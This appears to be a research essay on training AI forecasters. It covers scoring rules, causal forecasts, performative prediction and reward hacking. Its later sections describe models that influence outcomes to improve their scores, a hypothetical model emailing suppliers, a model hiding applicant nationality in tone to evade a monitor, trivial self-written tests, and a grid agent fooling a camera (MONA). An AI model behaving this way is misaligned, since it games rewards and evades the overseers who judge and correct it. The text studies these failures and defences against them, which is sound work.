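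Honest report: 0.95 × (0.25 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.0475 / 0.05) ≈ 0.30

False report: 0.95 × (0.0475 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.49 / 0.05) ≈ 0.54

The division cancels out the probabilities, so the expert's average score is the same as if the ministry had tried both programmes. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and rarely chosen questions count for more, students have a reason to prepare for all of them.

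With random choice, the ministry must sometimes adopt a programme it expects to do worse, which here lowers the overall chance of success from 50% to about 48%. Choosing at random less often reduces this loss but makes the scores noisier, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. If the ministry picks the lower-ranked programme once in a thousand decisions, it must multiply the score by 1,000 when it does. An honest expert who gave B a 5% chance would get a penalty of about 900 if B were chosen and succeeded. One such result could outweigh everything else in a training run. Random choice is therefore most practical where a government makes many similar small decisions, such as which letter to send to late taxpayers, and a parliament is unlikely to choose a pension system this way.

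*Proxy Forecasting* suggests asking instead about something observable that the decision won't affect. For example, both health programmes might already be running in a few towns, which will publish results next year whatever the ministry does. The expert could forecast those results, and the ministry could choose the programme with the better forecast now and pay the expert later. This removes the expert's reason to lie, but the forecasts are useful only to the extent that results in a few towns are a guide to results across the country.

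Scoring two experts against each other can also keep them honest. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the decision maker does this and considers only the most favorable forecast for each option. If one expert gives A a 1% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%, the ministry adopts A. The first expert's expected Brier score is 0.49 and the second's is 0.25, so the first loses by 0.24. An expert no longer gains by steering the ministry towards an option whose outcome is easy to predict, because both experts are scored on the same option. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) also uses a zero-sum contest to identify the best option without seeing what the other options would have led to.

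Such a contest can reward honesty without random choice, but it can't correct a mistake that both experts share. If two copies of a model sincerely believe that A has a 1% chance, the ministry will adopt B every time, and no result will ever prove them wrong. Random choice would eventually expose the mistake because the ministry would sometimes try A.

The ministry could also ask for a recommendation and pay the expert a share of the result. If success is worth $100 million and the expert gets 1%, recommending A earns an average of $500,000 and B $50,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer analysed this arrangement in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020). *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) similarly scores a recommendation by its value to the person receiving the advice. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker who wants the best average result can get an honest recommendation without choosing at random.

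But rewarding the expert with a share of the result gives them no reason to state an accurate probability. The expert earns the same whether they give A a 50% or a 90% chance, as long as the ministry adopts it. The reward is also as noisy as an investment return. If the alternative to A had a 45% chance of success instead of 5%, separating the two programmes' success rates by two standard errors would take about 800 trials of each. The expert could also profit for years by recommending policies that usually do well but occasionally end in disaster, like a manager who sells insurance against a crash.

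### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even an honest forecaster may give a conditional forecast when policy advice needs a causal one. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome in cases where a government adopts a policy. A causal forecast is the probability of that outcome if the government were to adopt the policy regardless of the circumstances. The two differ when the same circumstances influence both the decision and the outcome.

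Suppose a government is considering a stimulus programme to prevent a rise in unemployment. In this example, the programme lowers the chance of a rise by 10 points whatever the state of the economy, but governments use it mostly in recessions:

| | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| How common this is | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the government adopts the stimulus | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that unemployment rises with the stimulus | 60% | 10% |
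| Chance that unemployment rises without it | 70% | 20% |

The correct conditional forecasts are:

With the stimulus: (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.44 ≈ 46%

Without it: (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.56 ≈ 27%

Here 0.44 and 0.56 are the overall chances that the government does and doesn't adopt the stimulus. A minister who mistook these forecasts for the effect of the policy would conclude that it raises the risk by 19 points. The causal forecasts give each state of the economy its normal weight:

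With the stimulus: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%

Without it: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

Training on past outcomes teaches a model the conditional answer. Across cases where governments adopted the stimulus, a model that answered 30% would have an expected Brier score about 0.027 worse than one that answered 46%. A proper score would therefore penalize the model for answering 30%, the number the minister needs. Random choice also solves this problem, because a government that decides by lottery is no more likely to adopt the stimulus in a recession than at any other time.

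Without a lottery, the model can forecast each set of circumstances separately and then combine the results, as in the calculation of the 30% and 40%. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute described this approach to Astral Codex Ten. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a person to forecast but adds little to the cost of running a model. At least one company already does something similar, though no studies show how well it works.

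The method gives the right answer only if the model includes every important circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome. If the government acts on confidential warnings of a bank failure, a forecast that leaves out those warnings will still make the stimulus look harmful. The circumstances must also come before the decision. Comparing only cases with the same level of consumer spending after the stimulus, for example, would hide any benefit that came through higher spending.

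### Replaying a simulated history

AI systems have struggled even with conditional forecasts. According to a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement. They still considered AI systems worse than the best human forecasters on these questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better answer.

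Nobody can replay real history to check a causal forecast, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization in which players build up rival societies. A researcher can save a game, change a single decision, and play it again many times from the same point. For example, a player could build a city wall in 1,000 replays and not in another 1,000. If enemies captured the city in 30% of the replays with the wall and 40% of those without it, the wall would have reduced the risk of capture by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. The researcher could then score a model's causal forecast against this result.

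The test also needs games in which players make their own choices, so that it can distinguish causal from conditional forecasting. If players mostly build walls around cities already in danger, walled cities may fall more often even though walls protect them. A model that can do both kinds of forecasting should give one answer about cities whose players chose to build walls and a different answer about the effect of adding a wall to a given city.

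Xu and colleagues list a related benchmark, ForecastBench-Sim, which scores forecasts of alternative events in a simulated world. Simulations like these give a trainer outcomes for options that nobody adopted, so an evaluator doesn't have to judge what seems plausible. But those outcomes are true only of the simulation, and a model could learn the rules of Freeciv and still misjudge how voters or companies would respond to a new tax. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and in the real world, which would make the game useful for measuring them. That hope is reasonable but untested, and the game would need to be much more realistic to train a model to advise governments than to measure those gaps.

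### Ranking strategies by fixed rules

A company or government usually has to choose a strategy long before any result arrives. In Manchuliantsau (2026), *From Checker to Forecaster*, language models propose strategies and extract facts about them, and a system called RouteCast uses these facts to rank the strategies by fixed rules. The models can suggest scores for separate criteria, but RouteCast calculates the total itself and ignores any total in a model's output. It then freezes the ranking so nobody can adjust it once the outcome is known.

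RouteCast can also break a strategy into steps, each with a cost and a probability of success. Past success rates provide the starting probabilities, and the program raises or lowers them by at most half to reflect the evidence. For a strategy with two steps, the expected value is:

Value = −c₁ + p₁ × (−c₂ + p₂ × V)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two steps, p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of success, and V is the value of reaching the goal. The second cost applies only if the first step succeeds. Suppose a start-up can spend $1 million on a prototype with a 50% chance of working. If it works, the start-up can spend $4 million on a safety trial with a 40% chance of success, to reach a market worth $50 million. The strategy is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−4 + 0.4 × 50) = $7 million.

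If the model leaves out the safety trial, the calculated value rises to −1 + 0.5 × 50 = $24 million. Manchuliantsau found this weakness in internal tests and proposes an automatic check for missing steps. The weakness shows that fixed rules don't remove the reliance on plausibility. A model can't change how the program calculates the value, but it can choose what goes into the calculation, so training it to maximize the score would reward it for leaving out risks.

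Manchuliantsau tested RouteCast on 21 start-ups from 2012 to 2014, of which 6 later succeeded and 15 did not. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5 on average:

| | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RouteCast, whole strategy | 0.756 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
| Simple fixed formula | 0.700 | 0.406 to 0.948 |
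| Language model, company names hidden | 0.678 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
| Language model, company names shown | 0.761 | 0.515 to 0.944 |

Of only 90 possible pairs of a success and a failure, RouteCast ranked 68 correctly and the language model without company names ranked 61, a difference far too small to show that either is better. The language model scored higher with names, possibly because it recognised some of the companies. Breaking the strategies into steps lowered RouteCast's AUC by 0.144, though this could also be due to chance. Manchuliantsau, who is developing a commercial version, presents the results as a test of feasibility and doesn't claim an advantage over language models.

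The next planned test will register strategies in advance and check whether they reach set milestones after 30, 90 and 180 days. That would replace part of the stand-in score with real outcomes within months. But a company choosing between competing strategies will usually follow only one. If it follows RouteCast's top-ranked strategy, the milestones will show whether RouteCast rated that strategy too highly, but not whether it ranked a better one too low.

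## When the forecaster can influence the outcome

Grading forecasts against outcomes removes the reward for impressing an evaluator. But if a forecast can affect the outcome, this grading also gives the model an incentive to make the forecast come true, or to change the record that the trainer grades it against. Some researchers recommend rewarding the model for an evaluator's approval instead because that can remove this incentive, but it also brings back the reward for impressing the evaluator.

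### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank decides that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which becomes wrong when too many drivers follow it.

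The usual theory of proper scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't influence the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in his 1956 paper on the subject, and most later work also makes it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast p that a struggling airline will go bankrupt this year. Suppliers and passengers read it, and the higher the forecast, the more of them abandon the airline:

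Chance of bankruptcy = 0.3 + 0.5p

Only a forecast of 60% matches the chance it produces, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. But the expected Brier score is:

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

The score improves as p rises, so the model does best by forecasting 100%:

| Forecast | Chance of bankruptcy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

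A forecast of 100% is 20 points too high even after its effect on the airline, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the model's penalty. But it also makes the outcome more predictable, by raising the risk of bankruptcy from 60% to 80%. The part of the penalty due to unavoidable uncertainty therefore falls from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which more than makes up for the error.

With a healthier airline, the incentive would be reversed. If the chance of bankruptcy were 0.1 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast would be 20%, with an expected score of 0.16, but the model would get its best expected score, 0.10, by forecasting 0%. Training on the Brier score rewards the model for steering toward whichever outcome is easier to make predictable, whether or not that outcome is good.

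Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this problem is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the chance it produces. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, they also derive a limit on the error:

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|

Here f(p) is the chance of the event after the forecast p becomes known, and L is the greatest rate at which that chance changes with the forecast. In the airline example L is 0.5, so the error can't exceed 25 points. If L were 0.1, the limit would be 5 points.

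Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. On yes-or-no questions, a trainer who knows L can design a proper rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the rule must treat similar errors very differently. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a human expert who would earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

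Even an honest forecaster may be able to choose between accurate forecasts that lead to different outcomes. In another of their examples, depositors read a forecast of whether their bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be exactly right. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the model no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably not be followed by a run. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that calibrated predictions of this kind can always be found efficiently, but warns that they are not always desirable.

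Arun imagines a case with higher stakes, in which several AI companies use a shared forecast to coordinate cautious release schedules. The model forecasts that competition will make most of them speed up. Each company reads the forecast, decides that slowing down alone is too risky, and speeds up as well, so the forecast is accurate mainly because the companies read it.

### Whether training rewards the influence

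A self-fulfilling forecast earns a better score, but training reinforces it only if the trainer compares answers that led to different outcomes. Suppose the newspaper publishes every forecast before the trainer grades it. Across many airlines like this one, forecasts of 100% will score better than forecasts of 60%, so training will make forecasts of 100% more common.

The trainer can instead ask the model for several answers, publish one, and grade only the others. None of the graded answers has affected the airline, so the best of them is the one closest to the chance of bankruptcy after the published forecast. If the first published forecasts are 100%, bankruptcies happen 80% of the time, and training moves the model towards 80%. Publishing 80% lowers the rate to 70%, and further rounds lead to 65%, 62.5% and eventually 60%.

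Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles in this way if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the loss function meets certain conditions. In one of their counterexamples, an event always happens when the forecast is below 50% and never happens when it is above, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100% forever.

Training on past events doesn't reward influence either, but it may not teach the model to ignore its influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that historical data contain no cases where the model's own forecast could have changed the outcome, so the data don't determine how the model will handle such cases. If the model has learned to search for the answer with the best expected score, it could start making self-fulfilling forecasts once people act on what it says.

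Developers could also select for influence without training on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists selection pressure as one way the problem can arise. For example, a developer might release several versions of a model and keep the one with the best record on published forecasts. A version that tended to push events towards certainty would have an advantage, even if every version had trained only on the past.

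### Influence on the record

A forecaster can also profit from an outcome that never happened if it is officially recorded as having happened. *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (Allyn, 2026), published by NPR, describes an investigation into suspected tampering with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket was using the sensor to settle bets on the daily high temperature in Paris. According to NDTV Profit's *Polymarket Trader Wins $37,000 After Unusual Paris Temperature Spike*, which cites Bloomberg, the reading jumped to nearly 22°C on 15 April 2026 after staying around 18°C for most of the day. No nearby station recorded a similar rise, and the French weather service filed a police complaint.

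The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike* reports that one account made $21,000 from these bets. The tampering was still only suspected at the time of these reports. Republika's *Ај се кладиме дека утре ќе врне*, an article from North Macedonia, says Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport but didn't cancel the existing bets. The article also mentions gamblers who threatened an Israeli journalist after he reported a missile strike near Jerusalem. They and others had bet nearly a million dollars on whether Iran would strike Israel that day.

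Trainers often rely on the same kinds of record. Han and colleagues' daily training questions include one about the highest temperature in Dallas. If a model had given a 1% chance to a Paris reading above 20°C on 15 April, it would have received a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible, even though it had probably forecast the actual weather well. One corrupted outcome among thousands does little harm. But if a model could corrupt records itself, training would reward it each time it succeeded.

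A model that can send messages, spend money or edit web pages has many more ways to affect a record than one that only states probabilities. Trainers can make tampering harder by requiring two independent sources for each outcome. In the Paris case, comparing the sensor's readings with those from nearby stations would have been enough reason to exclude the question.

### Removing the reward for influence

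One fix is to score only forecasts that nobody acted on. Before each question, the trainer could choose at random whether to hide the forecast until the question resolves, hiding about one in ten. Only hidden forecasts would earn a reward, so the model couldn't raise its reward by influencing readers unless it interfered with the random choice or leaked a hidden forecast. The drawback is that readers can't use the hidden tenth of the forecasts, and the trainer has only that tenth to train on.

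This method also changes what the model learns to predict. Suppose the airline has a 40% chance of bankruptcy if no forecast is published. The model then does best by answering 40%, but publishing that answer raises the chance to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%. Readers therefore see the probability that would have applied if no forecast had been published. A trainer who publishes one answer and grades others avoids this mismatch, because the graded answers are about what happens when a forecast is published.

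Another repair is to make forecasters compete. Suppose two models forecast the bankruptcy, the newspaper publishes their average, and each model's reward is the other's Brier score minus its own. If one forecasts 100% and the other 60%, the average is 80% and the chance of bankruptcy becomes 70%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.30 and 0.22, so the model with the exaggerated forecast gets an expected reward of −0.08. In this example, a model does best by forecasting 60%, whatever the other forecasts.

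Zero-sum scoring works because one forecaster can gain from a more predictable world only if another loses. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson develops the idea for conditional forecasts. A forecast affects the airline only through people's reactions, so the trainer can ask for two probabilities, one for if suppliers keep extending credit and one for if they stop. The forecasts don't change either probability, but they may still influence what the suppliers do. As in the choice between two health programmes, zero-sum scoring can remove the reward for influencing that decision. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can do this.

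The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and is already giving its best response to the others. Hudson also ran an experiment in a small artificial world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Without zero-sum scoring, the model learned to steer decisions towards predictable actions. Its forecasts across all actions became less accurate, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, forecast accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept improving. In a second test, the model had already learned to manipulate decisions. Making two different predictions from that model compete removed the manipulation faster than training that ignored the model's influence. Nobody has yet shown that this works with language models and real events.

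Instead of changing how the forecast is scored, Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the model to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. But people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so the model might conclude that something strange had happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. A public commitment to ignore the forecast whenever a particular random number comes up would make an unread forecast less strange. However, other AI systems could guess the unread forecast and act on their guess, so the forecast might still affect the outcome.

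For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues think the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI systems at all. They are generally pessimistic about asking it to assume that nobody reads its output. But predictions about a world without powerful AI would be a poor guide to many of the long-range questions people want answered, such as what will happen to jobs by 2035.

### Approval as a safeguard

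All these repairs still base the reward on outcomes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues for basing it on approval instead. The paper addresses reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward for behavior its designers don't want, and especially schemes that take several steps.

Suppose a model forecasts the airline's bankruptcy in January and can send emails for the rest of the year. In March it writes to the suppliers and frightens some of them into cutting off credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good score in December can reinforce every step that led to it, including the email. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, breaks this link by changing what each step earns:

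Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's estimate of the step's future usefulness

The overseer judges the email when the model writes it, without seeing what it leads to, and rewards the model only if the email looks like a good idea. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the scheme, because the model gets no extra reward if the scheme later succeeds.

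Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did much better on tests it had not written.

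In the second environment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. The monitor almost never flagged this, and the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the model's decisions.

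The third environment is closest to the Paris case. A simple program moves around a grid and earns a point for each block it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a block falling in. With a long enough planning horizon, the program learned to push one block in front of the camera and then score twice. With MONA, it pushed a single block into the hole as intended.

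The researchers designed these small environments to make multi-step schemes possible, so the results don't show how often such schemes would appear elsewhere. But the same grades can lead to very different behavior, depending on whether later rewards reinforce earlier steps.

### Approval has to stay separate from outcomes

Showing the overseer what each step led to might improve its judgment, but it can also bring back the hidden signals. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable decision.

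A prediction market could cause the same problem if the overseer used it to estimate how useful a step would be. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the overseer why. Farquhar and colleagues also see a risk in Liang and colleagues' method of grading with simulated hindsight, because it makes approval depend on consequences. They think judging in advance is safer for future superhuman models.

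For a forecaster, this safeguard removes the information that makes a grade accurate. Stating a probability and a rationale is a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent a model from gaming a single step. A model trained only on the overseer's judgment would have the same incentive to write long, convincing rationales as any other model trained on approval. It would also get no reward for a correct forecast that the overseer found absurd. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of drawback and illustrate it with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify the loss of performance.

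### Choosing a reward for each step

Outcome rewards give a model an incentive to influence the world, whereas approval rewards give it an incentive to influence its evaluator. Influencing the evaluator mostly leads to bad forecasts, which real outcomes will eventually expose. Outcomes may not expose a model that influences the world, because the harm it does can make its forecasting record excellent.

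Checking a model's calibration reveals some of this influence. If a model forecasts 100% for airlines like the one above, only 80% of them will go bankrupt, and the gap will show after a few dozen cases. But if a model always picks 90% for banks where 10% would have been an equally honest forecast, nine in ten of those banks will suffer a run, and the model will look perfectly calibrated.

A trainer can use the Brier score to grade the stated probability and an overseer's approval to grade the other steps, such as searches, emails and purchases. The trainer must then ensure that a good Brier score reinforces only the probability and the reasoning behind it. If it also reinforces earlier actions, training will again reward the March email.

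This arrangement gives up some accuracy, because the model no longer learns from outcomes which searches are useful. The loss may be modest, since the model that Ye and colleagues trained improved much more by using its evidence better than by finding better articles. An overseer can easily recognise a sensible search, so the added safety of grading research steps by approval seems worth the lost accuracy. But approval is a poor substitute for outcomes when grading the probability itself.

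### Forecasters that take no other actions

A model that only answers questions can influence events only through the people and programs that read its answers. It can't influence a past event, or the outcome of a question whose forecast stays sealed until resolution. It also has almost no influence over tomorrow's weather, whoever reads the forecast. For these questions, a trainer can use outcome rewards without much concern about self-fulfilling forecasts, provided that the records are sound.

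The trainer should also reward each forecast separately. If the reward is based on the total score over a year, a model could gain by giving a misleading forecast in January that makes a question in June easier. Arun thinks a model would struggle to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly, but could do so more easily when many people rely on its answers. He expects the problem to become much harder if the model also acts between forecasts, and notes that forbidding it to act would severely limit its usefulness.

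Forecasts for governments and companies are the most likely to affect the outcomes they predict, because they are meant to change decisions. A health ministry that orders vaccines after an epidemic forecast has used the forecast well, even though the vaccines may make it look wrong by preventing the epidemic. Long horizons make this problem worse by giving people more time to react.

The rationale can also influence the outcome. Suppose a more persuasive article about the airline makes readers respond more strongly, so that the chance of bankruptcy becomes 0.3 + 0.6p. A forecast of 100% now raises the chance to 90%, and the expected Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.10. Training would therefore reward persuasive writing, even though the trainer only scores the number against the outcome. Publishing one answer and grading others removes this reward too, because nobody outside the training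 run reads the rationales that training reinforces.

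## Testing whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long ones

A trainer can use real outcomes only for questions that resolve within months, so a model's accuracy on five-year questions depends on whether it applies what it learned from shorter ones. AI forecasters now have excellent records on short questions but almost no record on long ones. A good record on short questions is also consistent with more than one explanation of what a model has learned.

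### Two models with the same record

Two models could have the same Brier score on questions that resolved within three months even though only one has learned to predict. The other, like Arun's fictional Requiem, predicts well only when someone will check the answer and otherwise writes what will impress its reader.

The first model would be less accurate on a five-year question than on short ones, because more unexpected events can happen in five years, but it would still use the evidence well. The second would give whatever answer a reader finds most convincing, even if it had the information to make a better forecast.

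A developer could end up with the second model without rewarding long forecasts based on whether people approve of them. Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences before training them to forecast. Outcome rewards on short questions may then correct the habit of pleasing the reader on those questions but not on long ones.

A model could also fail on long questions because its skills work only on short ones. Its accuracy on short questions might come from reading the news quickly or copying market prices, which help little with a question about 2035. A good test has to distinguish this lack of ability from a habit of trying to impress the reader, because the two problems need different fixes.

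### Where AI forecasters stand

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores probability forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of economic figures, share prices and similar records. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, superforecasters still led in October 2025 with a Brier score of 0.081, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called that gap modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

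By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, the best one, from the start-up Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

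Most of this evidence comes from short horizons. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submission and a preliminary one after about ten. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions skew towards the shortest horizons. The name of Cassi's entry, Cassi-2026-05-10, suggests that the company submitted it on 10 May. If so, none of its forecasts scored by the time the institute announced parity could have had a horizon much longer than two months.

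The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better, and that they rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

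AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. Its questions had horizons of up to four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future, a blog by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions without the AI systems seeing the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the AI team's score is:

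Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

The AI team averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports an average of −1.25 for spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season, again too small a difference to rule out luck. The four best individual forecasters that summer were all human. The spring tournament opened on 7 January and its questions resolved by the end of May, so every forecast looked less than five months ahead.

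Some of the skill behind these results may not carry over to longer horizons. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on its market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than that price, and that none had beaten it after he adjusted for the number of tests. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system that stays close to a good price will appear expert, but most five-year questions have no such price.

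Research skills could carry over only partly to long questions. The blog Telling the Future reports that Preseen's system read Amharic election results for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Such research is most useful when the answer depends on something already under way. The blog also says AI systems can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies, which should help at any horizon where the past is still a guide.

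### What longer horizons have shown so far

The best evidence on long horizons comes from human forecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. Their advantage on short questions also held for events most of a year away.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on topics where specialists had shown no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. Short-range results therefore gave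 some indication of where accuracy would decline more slowly. However, the researchers deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, which are easier to forecast than most political questions.

A comparison over about three years offers less support for relying on short records. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so the superforecasters' records didn't give them an advantage over people who knew the subject. But the experts may have been good forecasters too, so the result doesn't show that the superforecasters' short-range skill failed to carry over.

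Older human forecasts add little because many of them are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that studied them, cites the difficulty of deciding what counts as a "significant number". All this human evidence is also about forecasting ability. Nobody had trained these people with different rewards for short and long questions, so their records can't show what such training does to a model.

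There is less evidence for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten calls the 25-year study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-range forecasting, but notes that it covers only humans. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

Chandak and colleagues split their test of OpenForecaster by month and found that its accuracy fell gradually from May to August 2025, though it had better Brier scores than the original model in every month. This suggests that the training stays useful over time, but it is little evidence of how well the model forecasts further ahead. The model could read news from up to a month before each question resolved, so an August question didn't require it to look further ahead than a May one. The August result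 is also based on only 47 questions.

A benchmark called Daily Oracle comes closer to testing long horizons, since it asks models about news from well after their training text ends. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that as that text aged over four years, performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but didn't remove it. A question written from later news can still give away some of what happened in between, so a real four-year forecast would probably be harder.

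Forecasts of AI progress suggest another reason that skill on short questions may not carry over to long ones. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, that year. A forecaster who starts from past frequencies and adjusts them slightly will usually do well over three months, when little changes. The same method may do worse over ten years, because a trend has more time to move outcomes away from those frequencies. Some experts think the repeated underestimates may amount to a single large error, since all AI capabilities are correlated, and expect later forecasts to be better.

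### Consistent forecasts up to 2028

OpenForecaster's developers also tested it on questions that resolve as late as 2028. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so Chandak and colleagues checked whether related forecasts fit together. They measured each inconsistency in two ways: by the profit a trader could guarantee, and by a statistical measure that allows for ordinary noise in the forecasts. The table shows how much inconsistency changed with training, so negative numbers are improvements:

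| Check | Guaranteed profit | Statistical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two events and their combination (AND) | −75% | −42% |
| An event and its logical consequence | −67% | −39% |
| The same question in different words | −33% | −17% |
| Two events and the chance of at least one (OR) | −12% | +28% |
| An event and its opposite | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks together | −15% | −4% |

Results improved on the first measure in nine of the ten checks and on the second in seven. The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, which are much too large to match these detailed results.

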